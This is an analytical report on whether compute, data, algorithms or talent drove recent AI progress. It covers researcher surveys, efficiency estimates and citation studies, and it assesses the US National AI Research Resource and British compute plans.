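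### Why heavy users worry most

People who used more GPU-hours were significantly more worried about having enough compute in the future, and academics with the highest use were the most worried. According to Gelles and colleagues, heavier users had also changed their plans more often because they lacked compute. These users were more likely to agree that compute had driven AI progress over the past decade and would do so over the next.

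Gelles and colleagues suggest that researchers sort themselves into high-compute and low-compute work. This sorting alone could explain why heavy users of compute value it more, though some may also have learned its value by using it.

A survey can find a strong link between using compute and believing that it drives AI progress even if using it has changed no one's mind, because people who already believe this may choose work that needs more compute. Suppose 200 students started doctorates in 2017, and 80 of them already held this belief. Sixty of these believers and 20 of the 120 sceptics chose to work on large models, and so became heavy compute users. If nobody had changed their mind by 2022, 75% of the 80 heavy users would call compute a driver of progress, compared with 17% of the 120 light users.

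If experience creates the belief, giving GPUs to light users should make many of them want more. If people sort themselves into light and heavy users, most light users will carry on as before, and heavy users will take up most of the new supply. Gelles and colleagues warn that offering compute to everyone could then widen the gap between the two groups. CSET surveyed people only once, so its results can't distinguish between the two explanations. A programme with more applicants than GPUs could test them by allocating the GPUs by lottery and asking winners and losers the same questions two years later.

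The greater worry among heavy academic users is easier to explain. They compete with companies on university budgets, in the kind of research where money buys the biggest advantage, so the academics who use the most compute may also be the ones who are really short of it.

### Frontier labs and universities

Surveys with few frontier-lab respondents are weak evidence of how views at those labs differ from views elsewhere. The 2025 interviews by Field and colleagues give some idea of the difference, although only seven participants worked at frontier labs. The interviewers asked whether there was already a clear path to AI systems that can do AI research.

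Lab scientists mostly saw a path forward through step-by-step improvement of existing methods. Academics disagreed more, and several saw major obstacles that only new concepts would overcome. One PhD student doubted that current language models could produce ideas that change a whole field, partly because even people can't recognise such ideas in advance. But a professor saw no obstacle to automating a PhD student's work, given enough compute. He described that work as a huge search through possible designs and settings.

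The answers bear on what will matter for future progress, though the question did not ask what drove past progress. People who expect existing methods to improve steadily have reason to want more compute, data and engineers, while those who think an essential concept is missing have more reason to fund people who might find it.

Each side had an explanation for the other's view. Lab scientists pointed to experience, and one said that colleagues inside the labs remembered sceptics' arguments from two and four years earlier and had watched them turn out to be false. Lab leaders also encouraged staff to discuss AI that improves itself, while participants said that discussing it in universities could lose someone funding or get them "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

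Academics had their own reasons for caution, including AI's long history of failed promises and a peer review system that rewards people who find faults. "Skepticism is like a cultural thing in academia", said one professor. Some sceptics added that labs have a reason to exaggerate because they answer to investors. Academics also have an interest in what drives progress, though this didn't come up in the interviews. A professor with four GPUs can still make an important contribution if progress depends on new concepts, but probably not if it depends mostly on scale.

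Selection could explain much of the divide, since lab participants said that "deep believers" tend to leave universities for the labs. The four former lab scientists had mixed views, which might mean that people become more doubtful after leaving a lab or that doubters are the ones who leave, but four people are too few to tell.

The divide seems to be between frontier labs and everyone else, rather than between companies and universities. The three participants from other companies and the two from nonprofits mostly expected major obstacles, as several academics did. In the much larger 2023 AI Impacts survey, Grace and colleagues found that academics and people in industry gave the same median probability, 5%, that AI would cause human extinction or a similar disaster. Most of the industry respondents presumably didn't work at frontier labs.

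So far, events fit the lab scientists' expectations better. A year after the interviews, AI systems were doing more of Anthropic's research and development work than someone who expected automation to stall without a new concept would have predicted. But even if lab scientists are right about the path to automated research, they could be wrong about how much of the field's past progress came from compute.

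### Seniority

None of these surveys breaks down by career stage what researchers think drives AI progress, though there are good reasons to expect a difference. Professors with grants can hire people and may mainly notice that good ones are hard to find, while PhD students can't hire anyone but do have to wait for GPUs. If professors were common among CSET's academics, this could help explain why so many respondents put hiring first.

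Lee and colleagues found no significant differences between researchers with more and fewer years in the field in how many GPUs they had, whether a lack of compute had stopped their experiments, or how often they thought more compute would have made others value their work more. The GPU result is partly due to the question, because professors gave the average number of GPUs available to each researcher in their group. A professor and her student could therefore be expected to give roughly the same answer.

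Job title made more difference than years of experience. Students were the most likely to say that a lack of compute had kept them from reproducing earlier results. They differed significantly from researchers at large companies (p = .002) but not from professors (p = .026), because Lee and colleagues lowered the significance threshold to .005 to account for making ten comparisons.

The closest published breakdown of opinions is from AI Impacts and covers risk. The table shows the share of each group who saw at least a 5% chance of extremely bad effects, such as human extinction, from AI that can do every task better than people.

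| Group in the 2023 survey | Share giving at least 5% |
|---|---|
| All participants | 57.8% |
| At least 1,000 citations | 59.0% |
| At least 10,000 citations | 56.3% |
| Started a PhD by 2003 | 54.7% |
| At least 10 years in current field | 51.4% |
| At least 20 years in current field | 48.0% |

Grace and colleagues conclude that seniority had little effect, which is fair for citations. There may be a modest decline with years in the field, which the table understates because the group with at least 10 years includes everyone with 20, and "all participants" includes both. Neither citations nor years in the field had a significant effect on when people expected such AI, though these comparisons covered only 229 and 208 people.

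None of this shows whether senior researchers give compute more or less credit for progress, since people who agree that AI is dangerous can still disagree about whether compute or ideas made it so.

The AI Impacts data could show whether junior and senior respondents differ in their estimates of the effect of halving an input. An analyst would compare the two groups' median estimates, with and without the suspicious answers of 0% and 100%. This is possible only if the anonymised public file contains a usable measure of seniority for the people who gave those estimates.

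Even then, the sample might be small. To check who had responded, Grace and colleagues looked up citations and PhD dates for only 369 of the 2,778 respondents. If about a third of them received the questions about inputs, and each person saw three of the five, as in 2016, about 70 people would have answered any one question. If they were split into two equal groups, with the standard deviation of 25 points guessed earlier, the difference between the groups' medians would have a random error of about 15 points either way. That could reveal a large disagreement between generations but not a moderate one. AI Impacts could enlarge the sample by looking up the career stage of everyone who answered, if it still has their names.

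Outsiders would need the raw answers to the Georgetown survey to check whether the preference for hiring is related to career stage. CSET could run this check if it has information on respondents' career stage.

### Field and country

In CSET's survey, a larger share of academics worked in robotics and reinforcement learning, and a larger share of company researchers worked on language. Differences between fields could therefore explain some of the differences between the sectors and hide others. Gelles and colleagues list language modellers, staff of AI start-ups and academics who rely entirely on the cloud among the groups with distinctive needs or preferences, but they had too few respondents in these groups to draw strong conclusions.

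Hao and colleagues found no significant difference in GPU use between fields of foundation-model research such as language, vision and security. But 86% of the papers were about language, so only a large difference between fields would have been detectable.

Universities in the same country can also differ greatly. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* compares annual spending on computing research at 146 leading US research universities. The median was $6.1 million in states that qualify for a federal programme to strengthen research in states with less of it, and $14.9 million in the others. In the *$100K or 100 Days* survey, a teacher at an American liberal arts college said the college had no cluster, only a desktop computer with four RTX 3090s. A Swiss respondent expected the country's universities to share 10,000 H100s, while one in Oman said GPUs were hard to find in the Middle East.

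There is much less evidence about opinions in different countries. CSET surveyed only people at US institutions. Lee and colleagues received no answers from Africa and too few from Asia and Oceania to compare regions. In the interviews by Field and colleagues, a professor from China said that people there thought an intelligence explosion was impossible or many years away, and that Chinese companies cared more about useful applications. Participants with German and British connections described similar doubts in Europe. Field and colleagues call these comparisons speculative.

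The AI Impacts results seem to show the opposite. Researchers with a first degree from Asia expected machines to outperform people at every task 11 years earlier than other researchers did. Both findings could be right, because someone can expect human-level AI soon and still doubt that it will then improve itself explosively. The groups also differ. A researcher who took her first degree in Delhi and now works in California counts as Asian in the AI Impacts comparison, but her current colleagues may influence her opinions more than where she studied.

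## How the beliefs compare with measured causes of progress

Several groups have used records of past language models to estimate how much of the models' improvement came from more compute and how much from better methods. These estimates provide a check on some of the beliefs researchers reported in surveys. They support the belief that compute mattered a great deal over the past decade, but not all of them support the belief that it mattered most. They provide much less evidence about talent, which nobody has found a good way to measure.

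### Effective compute

Most of these studies use effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. If a new method reaches the same performance with half the operations, efficiency has doubled, and a lab that adopts it has twice the effective compute.

Because the two factors multiply, their contributions add up only in logarithms. Suppose physical compute grows fourfold a year and efficiency threefold. Effective compute then grows twelvefold, and the share due to physical compute is:

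ln 4 / (ln 4 + ln 3) = 1.39 / (1.39 + 1.10) ≈ 56%

The growth of physical compute is fairly well known. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November, estimates that it has been fivefold a year since 2020 for frontier language models, with a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold. Efficiency is much harder to measure because researchers have to infer it from models that differ in many ways.

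Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, made the estimate that most later work starts from. They gathered scores for how well 231 models from 2012 to 2023 predicted text from two standard collections, then fitted a formula that predicts a model's error from its size, the amount of training data and the year. The year captures improvement that more parameters and data can't explain. They estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3), a gain of nearly threefold a year.

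If this trend held from 2014 to 2023, efficiency rose about 22,000-fold, while physical compute rose about a million-fold. On a log scale, physical compute accounts for 58% of the combined growth. Ho and colleagues also calculated each factor's average contribution to better predictions, and attributed 60% to 95% of the improvement to scaling.

Newer estimates of efficiency are higher. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used scores on 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on a single scale of capability. To isolate the effect of compute, they compared Llama models that Meta trained with the same methods but in different sizes. Their central estimate was a sixfold efficiency gain a year, but results from the three Llama families ranged from almost no gain to 50-fold.

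Anson Ho, a lead author of both studies, reviewed the evidence in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. Ho's best guess was tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of twofold to 50-fold, and Ho warned that this guess might change from day to day. The table combines these rates with fivefold growth in physical compute.

| Efficiency estimate | Gain per year | Compute's share of progress |
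|---|---|---|
| Low end of Epoch AI's interval | 2× | 70% |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3× | 59% |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025 | 6× | 47% |
| Epoch AI's best guess | 10× | 41% |
| High end of Epoch AI's interval | 50× | 29% |

Even 29% is a large contribution, so the measurements support the 59% of CSET respondents who strongly agreed that compute had driven the past decade's progress. Whether compute accounted for most of that progress depends on which efficiency rate is right. The 2024 study is closest to the period those respondents were judging, and it attributes most of the progress to compute.

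Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) attribute a much larger share to compute. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, they analysed 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 and concluded that compute explains 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier.

That figure is probably too high. It rests on a comparison between Llama 2 and GPT-4.5, whose training compute differed by a factor of about 5,000. At the usual growth rate of fivefold a year, that increase would take more than five years, but the models came out less than two years apart. Llama 2 was the best early model in the data, although OpenAI had already released the stronger GPT-4. Mertens and colleagues also found that efficiency gains shared across the industry were 7.5-fold over roughly 1.6 years. If compute grew at its usual rate over the same period, it would account for about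 56% of the combined progress.

### Cheaper chips or bigger budgets?

AI Impacts asked about the price of computing, which is only one reason compute grew. Epoch AI estimates that a dollar has bought 49% more chip performance each year since 2023. On a log scale, this accounts for about a quarter of the fivefold annual growth in training compute. Most of the rest came from spending, as the cost of training a frontier model rose about 3.5-fold a year. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) gives similar long-run figures of 1.5-fold a year for cheaper hardware and 2.5-fold for investment.

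These rates are hard to reconcile with the answers AI Impacts received in 2022. The median respondent expected 60% less progress if prices had fallen more slowly, leaving a lab on a fixed budget with a quarter as much compute by the end of the period. Again in logarithms, a factor of four is only about 6% of a 22-billion-fold rise in effective compute. A 60% loss would require removing more than the entire million-fold growth in physical compute.

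More expensive chips might also have discouraged investment, and some abilities may appear only once models pass a certain size. Both effects would make the loss larger than 6%, but they would have to be enormous to raise it to 60%. The median answer therefore probably exaggerates the contribution of cheaper chips, even though compute as a whole contributed a lot.

### A few algorithms at a much larger scale

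Dividing progress into compute and efficiency assumes that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in small and large models. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this assumption by removing known improvements from small language models and measuring how much more compute the models then needed. Together, the improvements they tested, including the move to the Transformer, reduced the compute needed by less than tenfold. Adding published estimates for other improvements brought the total to less than 100-fold, far short of 22,000-fold.

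They then trained Transformers and LSTMs, the leading language design before the Transformer, at a range of sizes. The Transformer's advantage grew with scale. It needed about 8 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times less to reach a better one. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated the trend to the compute of 2023:

| Change | Estimated saving at 2023 scale |
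|---|---|
| From LSTMs to early Transformers | 352× |
| Better balance between model size and data | 3.7× |
| Improvements that work equally well at any scale | 2.6× |
| All together | about 3,360× |

The first two changes account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. Much of what earlier studies recorded as steady algorithmic progress may therefore have come from two inventions whose benefits grew as labs trained larger models.

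A simple formula from Cunningham and colleagues illustrates the problem. The usual accounting assumes C = A × T, where C is capability, A is the quality of algorithms and T is training compute. Suppose instead that C = min(A, T) × T, so that better algorithms help only when there is enough compute to exploit them. As long as A is larger than T, capability equals T². Quadrupling compute then makes capability 16 times as large, and the usual accounting attributes half of this gain, in logarithms, to algorithms, even though the algorithms did not improve.

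The 352-fold estimate should be treated with caution because Gundlach and colleagues trained no LSTM with more than about 10¹⁷ operations and extrapolated to 10²², so a small error in the slope would change the result a lot. Their total is also still 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000-fold estimate. But the direction of the effect is plausible, and it undermines the CSET survey respondents' forecast that algorithms would overtake compute as a driver of progress over the next decade. That forecast makes sense only if algorithms can improve without much larger models. If the largest gains need scale, slower growth in compute would slow algorithmic progress too.

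Cunningham and colleagues suggest, less pessimistically, that researchers may have developed algorithms that favour large models because they expected compute to keep growing. If they expected less compute, they might look for other kinds of improvement.

Recent progress fits the respondents' forecast somewhat better. Epoch AI reports that its index of frontier capabilities has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Reasoning was a new method, and the faster pace did not require training compute to grow faster. But none of these studies includes the extra compute that reasoning models use to answer questions.

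The same results are also relevant to the polls about scaling. Without the two large changes, a lab in 2023 would have needed roughly 1,300 times as much compute to get the same performance from an LSTM. So scaling the techniques of 2012 would not have been enough, although only a few new ideas were needed to make scaling work.

### Data on both sides of the division

A model with N parameters and D units of training text takes about 6 × N × D operations to train. Training on more data therefore takes more compute, and studies that divide progress into compute and algorithms count the extra data as compute. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts training dataset growth at 2.5-fold a year. If total compute grows fivefold a year, larger datasets account for about 57% of that growth and larger models for the rest.

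Ho and colleagues estimated how much scale and efficiency each contributed to the improvement between particular pairs of models. Between an early Transformer from 2018 and GPT-3, they attributed 57% of the improvement to more parameters, 36% to more data and 7% to efficiency.

By contrast, the usual method counts better data as algorithmic progress. If a lab removes spam from its training text and needs half as much compute as a result, the method records a doubling of algorithmic efficiency. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that they can't distinguish better data from better algorithms.

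In *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), Patel and Han tried to measure how much better data and better model designs each contributed. They took a published model design and a public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained small models on different combinations. At their largest scale, six years of better data reduced the compute needed 12-fold, and six years of better designs reduced it 3.7-fold. On a log scale, data accounts for about two-thirds of the sum of these reductions. However, the two overlap, since using the newest data and design together reduced compute only about 15-fold, not the 44-fold expected from multiplying them.

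Patel and Han warn that careful filtering probably helps small models more than large ones, which have room to learn from text of mixed quality. They also think better designs mattered mainly because they made very large training runs possible, which an experiment on small models can't detect. They tested only text that developers collected from public sources, not the expert-written examples or practice tasks that AI companies now pay for.

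Still, the experiment is good evidence that CSET respondents were right to rank data second among the past decade's drivers, and perhaps underrated it. The same measurements could even support ranking data first. Compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency threefold, and two-thirds of the efficiency gain comes from better data, so more and better data together account for about 60% of progress. Compute accounts for about 59%, and the two shares overlap because the compute used to process more data counts toward both.

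### Do more GPUs bring more citations?

All these studies are about models. Two others look at research papers, so they can compare authors who had very different amounts of hardware.

In *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (August 2026), Chen, Bao and colleagues examined 13,921 papers from three leading NLP conferences. For papers that stated the type and number of GPUs, they multiplied the number by each chip's maximum speed. They analyzed citations only for 2,194 papers from 2020 to 2023, which had had time to be cited.

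Among papers on the same topic from the same year, those with ten times as much GPU capability ranked 3.5 percentile points higher in citations on average (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 5.8). GPU capability explained only an extra 0.4% of the variation in citation rank. Each year, the best-equipped fifth of papers had 84% to 90% of the GPU capability but received only 27% to 32% of the citations.

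Hao and colleagues had also found a positive association in their study of foundation-model papers. Citations correlated modestly with the number of GPUs and more strongly with total chip speed. They acknowledged that reputation, professional networks and other institutional resources could explain part of the association. When Chen and colleagues adjusted for topic, year, venue and team size, the association became small but did not disappear. When they also adjusted for the authors' and institutions' earlier citation records, it fell only from 3.1 to 2.7 points in the papers they could compare.

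The two studies disagree about which aspect of hardware matters. Chen and colleagues found that citations were more consistently linked to the number of GPUs than to newer chips. Neither result is very secure, because many papers leave out hardware details and neither citation comparison accounted for how long the GPUs ran.

Compute could drive progress in the field even though a paper's compute is only weakly linked to its citations. The GPU count for a paper about a Llama model, for example, won't include the far larger compute Meta used to train the model. The citation studies therefore fit what many CSET respondents said about their own projects and don't contradict what they said about the field.

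### Why talent is missing from the accounts

Researchers write the algorithms and clean the data, so their work shows up as efficiency in measurements of progress. Efficiency is the improvement that remains after subtracting the effect of compute, so it can't show whether an improvement needed five exceptional people or 500 ordinary ones.

Some of it may also result from the compute researchers used for experiments, because small tests can mislead in both directions. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Gundlach and colleagues also point out that other ideas show their value only in large models. A researcher without enough compute could therefore have invented something as valuable as the Transformer and never found out.

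Mertens and colleagues found that some developers needed up to 61 times less compute than others to reach the same performance. Even within one company, models differed about 41-fold between the 90th and 10th percentiles. Skilled engineers could be responsible for much of this, but so could better data, help from a larger model or a decision to train for particular tests.

*Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (Douglas and Verstyuk, 2025) models AI output as K^0.2 × L^0.8, where K is the stock of computing equipment and L is the number of workers in relevant jobs. With these weights, doubling compute every two years doubles output every ten years, which is roughly how fast AI papers and patents have grown. Performance on AI benchmarks has doubled much faster, every 2.5 to 3 years.

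The labour weight of 0.8 comes from the share of income that US research organisations spend on staff. OpenAI reportedly spends nearly ten times as much on compute as on salaries, so the same reasoning would give it a labour weight of about 0.1. Halving the number of researchers would reduce output by 43% with a weight of 0.8 and by 7% with a weight of 0.1. The median answer in the 2022 AI Impacts survey, 25%, lies between these two results, so this approach can't show whether respondents were right.

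Headcount is also a poor measure of talent. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, notes that standard growth models imply enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. If that implication is wrong, a country could double its number of AI researchers and gain little, or lose a few and fall far behind.

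These studies also cannot test whether the CSET respondents were right to prefer hiring, because they estimate what contributed to past progress across many models, while the respondents were choosing what to add to one project.

AI companies may soon provide better evidence, because AI systems are increasing the supply of research labour much faster than hiring could. According to Globaia's summary, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated in October 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. METR guessed that AI help for researchers caused about 80% of the speedup, and ruled out faster growth in training compute. This suggests a shortage of research labour had been slowing Anthropic down, although the company relieved the shortage by using more compute.

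## Public computing for researchers: the US National AI Research Resource

AI companies that are short of researchers can now use compute to do some of the work researchers would do, but few universities have enough compute for this. The US government's main response is the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which gives researchers and teachers access to computers, datasets, AI models and training. Its supporters expect that many more people will be able to contribute to AI research as a result. CSET worried that most of the benefit would go to researchers who already use a lot of compute. Both could be right, because a programme can support hundreds of small teams and still give most of its computing time to a few large ones.

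### From task force to operations centre

The idea for the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) began with a letter about the urgent need for national AI research infrastructure. A 2020 law required the National Science Foundation (NSF), a federal agency that funds university research, and the White House science office to lead a task force of experts from universities, companies and government. The task force published its plan in January 2023 and suggested starting with a pilot, according to NSF's *U.S. NAIRR pilot brings cutting-edge AI resources to researchers and educators*.

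Gelles and colleagues put the cost of the NAIRR proposals at $2.25 billion. Musser noted in The Hill that the task force had reserved the largest sums "for large computing investments". CSET published its survey three months after the task force's report, so the results came too late to influence the plan.

NSF launched the pilot in January 2024, after President Biden's executive order on AI, and planned to run it for two years. UIDP, an association of universities and companies, reported that NSF had invested $30 million and that companies were contributing another $80 million a year in computing time and other in-kind resources. The partners included NVIDIA, OpenAI and Microsoft. If the reported value of their contributions is accurate, companies provided most of the pilot's resources.

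CSET estimated that the pilot's first computers had the combined speed of about 5,000 H100s. Meta and Microsoft had reportedly each bought more than 150,000. Researchers also used the pilot's computers for other scientific work, and the time set aside for AI projects was enough to train a model like GPT-3.5 once, but not one like GPT-4.

That time was equivalent to about 1.2 million H100-hours at full speed. NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* reports that the pilot supported more than 600 research teams in its first two years. If 600 teams had shared the initial time equally, each could have run four H100s for about three weeks. The pilot added more computers later, so the true average was probably higher. This is enough compute to help a team adapt a model or run an experiment, but still not enough to let it compete with a frontier lab.

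NSF kept NAIRR going after the pilot's planned end in January 2026. By September 2026, the pilot had reached about 900 research teams and educators in all 50 states, according to Bruch (2026) in *Strengthening America’s AI Ecosystem*. That month, NSF awarded $35 million over five years to the San Diego Supercomputer Center, working with the Texas Advanced Computing Center, for a permanent NAIRR Operations Center. The centre will run NAIRR's website, train and support users, and coordinate the agencies, companies and universities that supply resources. The award doesn't cover research or new infrastructure, according to Grantexec's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*.

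New computers will have to come from elsewhere. NSF has about $100 million for regional AI hubs, which will also use money or equipment from state governments and research institutions. At the 2024 price of about $30,000 each, $100 million would buy roughly 3,300 H100s, with nothing left for buildings, power or staff. The first deadline for proposals was November 4, 2026, so the hubs are unlikely to open before 2027. NSF has also awarded $83 million for research data systems. Together, the operations centre, hubs and data systems come to $218 million, a little under a tenth of the $2.25 billion originally proposed, not counting contributions from companies and states.

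NSF's overall budget is also uncertain. The Trump administration has continued to support NAIRR, but NSF requested only $3.96 billion in discretionary funding, which Congress sets each year, in its *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026). For 2026, the administration requested $3.9 billion but Congress approved $8.75 billion, according to ASME's *Trump Administration FY 2027 Budget Request Reiterates Proposals for Research Cuts*.

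### The argument for public compute

The case for NAIRR goes roughly like this:

1. Compute has driven much of AI's recent progress.
2. Companies and a few rich universities have far more of it than other researchers do.
3. The shortage keeps those other researchers out of important work.
4. Public compute would let them in, which would bring a wider range of people and ideas into AI.

The task force argued in its plan that unequal access "constrains the diversity of researchers in the field and the breadth of ideas". Ahmed and Wahed had published evidence for this in 2020. They called the gap between large firms and non-elite universities the "compute divide", and concluded that governments might have to provide a national research cloud.

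Ahmed and Wahed studied 171,394 papers from 57 computer science conferences. In 2012, a neural network trained on GPUs won ImageNet's image-recognition contest, and deep learning suddenly became popular. They treated this as a natural experiment, using trends at conferences outside AI to estimate how many papers each group would have published at AI conferences if deep learning hadn't taken off.

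Compared with that estimate, the largest technology firms published 44 more papers a year at each AI conference, and universities in the world's top 50 published 40 more. Universities ranked 201 to 300 published 14 fewer, and those ranked 301 to 500 published 5 fewer.

These results suggest that deep learning helped firms and elite universities, but they don't show that compute was the reason. Deep learning also made private datasets and trained researchers more valuable. Ahmed and Wahed themselves argue that expertise matters more in deep learning than in other parts of computer science, and they cite a study that counted 180 North American faculty members hired by large firms between 2004 and 2018. Their evidence about compute comes from a separate analysis of the words in papers, which suggests that large technology firms published more on deep learning than universities did. Those firms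 could have published more because they had hired experts in the subject.

The rise in elite universities' output is hard to explain by compute alone. Ahmed and Wahed say that these universities also lacked compute and large datasets, yet their output rose almost as much as the firms' did. Collaboration probably explains some of the increase, because an elite university could use a partner company's computers. But if firms wanted these partners for their trained scientists, as Ahmed and Wahed suggest, the universities got access to compute because they had talent.

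Some also hope that public compute would keep academics from leaving for companies. CSET found that most academics didn't consider compute a major reason they might leave, though some who did may already have left.

NAIRR can be worthwhile even if compute isn't the main driver of AI progress. Researchers at UC San Diego, for example, have used it to develop a model that helps plan radiation treatment for cervical cancer. Their work could help patients without bringing the field closer to more general AI. But NAIRR can widen participation only if it addresses what keeps people out, whether that is a lack of compute or something else.

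### What researchers wanted from the government

The CSET survey asked respondents which of five resources they would find useful for the government to provide. They could choose more than one.

| Resource | Number who chose it | Share of the 410 complete responses |
|---|---|---|
| Grant funding | 325 | 79% |
| Compute | 268 | 65% |
| Data | 238 | 58% |
| Technical staff | 148 | 36% |
| Guidelines, standards and frameworks | 124 | 30% |

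Gelles and colleagues report only the counts. The percentages are slightly too high if some people answered this question but didn't finish the survey.

Compute was much more popular here than in the question about doubling a project's budget, where only about a fifth of respondents would have bought it first. The two results are compatible, because a researcher who would rather hire an engineer than buy GPUs would still want free GPUs. The list also had no option for hiring researchers, so respondents who wanted to hire would probably have chosen grants. Gelles and colleagues suggest that respondents liked grants and compute because both are flexible.

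In principle, researchers should prefer a cash grant to compute of the same value, because they can spend the cash on compute or on something more useful. The exception is when the government can provide compute more cheaply than researchers can buy it. It may often be able to, since long-term cloud rental can cost more than three times as much as buying a similar machine. A small research group may not have enough work to keep such a machine busy, but many groups sharing it would. Public compute may therefore be a better use of money than grants that researchers spend on cloud computing, but not necessarily better than grants for hiring people.

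Grants have become harder to get since the survey. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* reports that NSF made about 20% fewer new awards in the 2025 financial year, although its total funding held steady. The success rate for proposals fell from 26% to 19%. NAIRR is too small to have caused much of this decline, but grants, the resource respondents chose most often, became scarcer while NSF was expanding access to compute.

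The survey also invited comments on the idea of national AI research resources, and 85 people responded. Of these, 38 mentioned compute, 27 guidelines or standards, 25 grants, 23 talent and 17 data. Most favoured more government involvement. One wrote that the compute available in academia was "multiple orders of magnitude smaller" than at large technology companies. Another wanted "30-40 year investments in PEOPLE, not 3-5 year investments in hardware".

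Eight people doubted that a national programme should focus on compute, some because they thought researchers could do plenty of useful work at a smaller scale. Five doubted that the government would keep its computers accessible, supported and up to date. The pilot soon gave them some reason for concern, because CSET calculated that a single supercomputer, Summit, made up 87.5% of its initial capacity, and Summit was due to shut down in October 2024, nine months after the pilot began.

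A few respondents also wanted technical staff, because moving a project to an unfamiliar computer takes time and skill. The comments are useful for understanding such reasons but are a poor guide to how common they are, because only about one in six respondents wrote anything, and people with strong opinions were probably more likely to do so.

### Who uses public compute?

Heavy compute users in the CSET survey were more likely than others to make compute their first spending priority. They also probably have software ready to run on large clusters and experience using them. Public compute could therefore widen the gap between heavy and light users, as CSET warned.

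Anyone can use the pilot's open datasets and models, but researchers have to apply for computing time. Suppose 60 users who already have plenty of compute each ask for 20,000 GPU-hours, 90 users who are new to large-scale computing each ask for 2,000, and NSF approves every request. The newcomers would be 60% of the users but receive only 13% of the GPU-hours. NSF could truthfully report that most of its users were newcomers, even though most of the computing time had gone to people who already had plenty.

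At first, researchers could apply for Summit, the pilot's largest computer, only if they expected to need at least 20% of it, or about 5,500 GPUs. Few academics used to working with four GPUs would have had such a project ready. Researchers with smaller projects could apply for smaller machines. According to FedScoop's *NSF, Energy announce first 35 projects to access National AI Research Resource*, 27 of the first 35 projects used NSF-funded computers, and only eight used Department of Energy computers, which included Summit.

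Musser wrote in The Hill that it would be "an enormous missed opportunity" to buy a lot of hardware and have researchers repeat the language modelling that companies were already doing. He wanted the government to support neglected subjects, such as AI safety, which by one estimate made up only 2% of AI research.

The pilot seems to have largely avoided this mistake. Its first projects included research on the safety of language models, synthetic data that protects privacy, and AI for identifying agricultural pests. A team at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette later used NAIRR to show how attackers could make AI coding assistants insert malicious code.

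Some safety research doesn't need much compute, as Musser also argued. But the National Deep Inference Fabric at Northeastern University, which will let researchers study what happens inside large language models, needs a powerful cluster. Buying compute can therefore be a way to support neglected research.

It's less clear who received most of the pilot's compute. The best figures on the use of national computing resources predate it. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* reports that researchers at R1 universities, the official category for those that do the most research, made up about 71% of users between 2014 and 2023 and used roughly three-quarters of the computing time.

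These figures imply that the average R1 user consumed only about 20% more computing time than the average user elsewhere, so R1 universities dominated mainly because they had more users. Whether they were overrepresented depends on what share of potential users worked there. The figures also can't show whether heavy users crowded out light ones, because R1 universities employ both.

NSF's announcements about the pilot give the number of teams, students and states, which could be high even if a few teams used most of the compute. But CSET estimated the pilot's total computing time from a public list of projects and their allocated hours, and the same list could be used to compare universities. NSF would then only need to ask teams how much compute they had used before the pilot to find out whether it mainly helped newcomers.

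NSF says the pilot enabled research that many teams would otherwise have found difficult or impossible. This is plausible, but to test it, NSF would have to compare these teams with similar applicants it turned down. Some of those applicants may have found GPUs elsewhere or done equally good work on a smaller scale.

A stronger reply from NAIRR's supporters is that it provides more than compute. Frank Würthwein, who directs the new operations centre, describes it as a step towards making AI resources "genuinely usable" across the country. Its documentation, training and outreach should matter most to people who have never used a supercomputer, which could reduce experienced users' advantage. Its budget also pays for the kind of technical support that 148 CSET respondents said would be useful.

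In *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?*, Gabrielle Allen and Michela Taufer argue that shared national resources can narrow the gaps between universities. But they accept that use remains concentrated, and ask whether researchers at poorer institutions will know how to use these resources. They attribute differences in use to the time and staff needed to apply for funding, whereas CSET suggested that researchers choose work that needs a lot of compute or a little. A professor with a heavy teaching load and no help with proposals may never apply, even if she would benefit greatly.

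The two explanations call for different policies. If light users have chosen work that doesn't need much compute, simpler applications won't change much, and the government would do better to offer these researchers grants. If they lack the time to apply, simpler applications could bring in many more of them. NSF's older ACCESS programme already approves small requests quickly and reserves competitive review for large ones. NSF could test whether this approach attracts more first-time applicants at some of the new hubs. It would need to decide soon how to continue such services, because its current award for ACCESS ends in 2027.

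### Plans in Britain and the EU

US officials consulted researchers about NAIRR at an NSF workshop in May 2024, where experts on AI and computing infrastructure discussed what a national resource should provide (*Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research*, 2024). But the pilot had already started, and people who attend a workshop on computing infrastructure probably care more about compute than the average AI researcher.

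Britain published its Compute Roadmap in July 2025. The first step, according to EPCC, the University of Edinburgh's supercomputing centre, is a group of National Compute Resources funded for at least five years, to 2031. This is longer than the two years NSF first planned for its pilot, and may reassure researchers who worry about losing access to public computers halfway through a project. One of the British machines, Cirrus, will grow from 256 to 640 nodes. It uses CPUs, which companies rarely use to train AI, so the expansion will probably help simulations and other scientific computing more than AI research.

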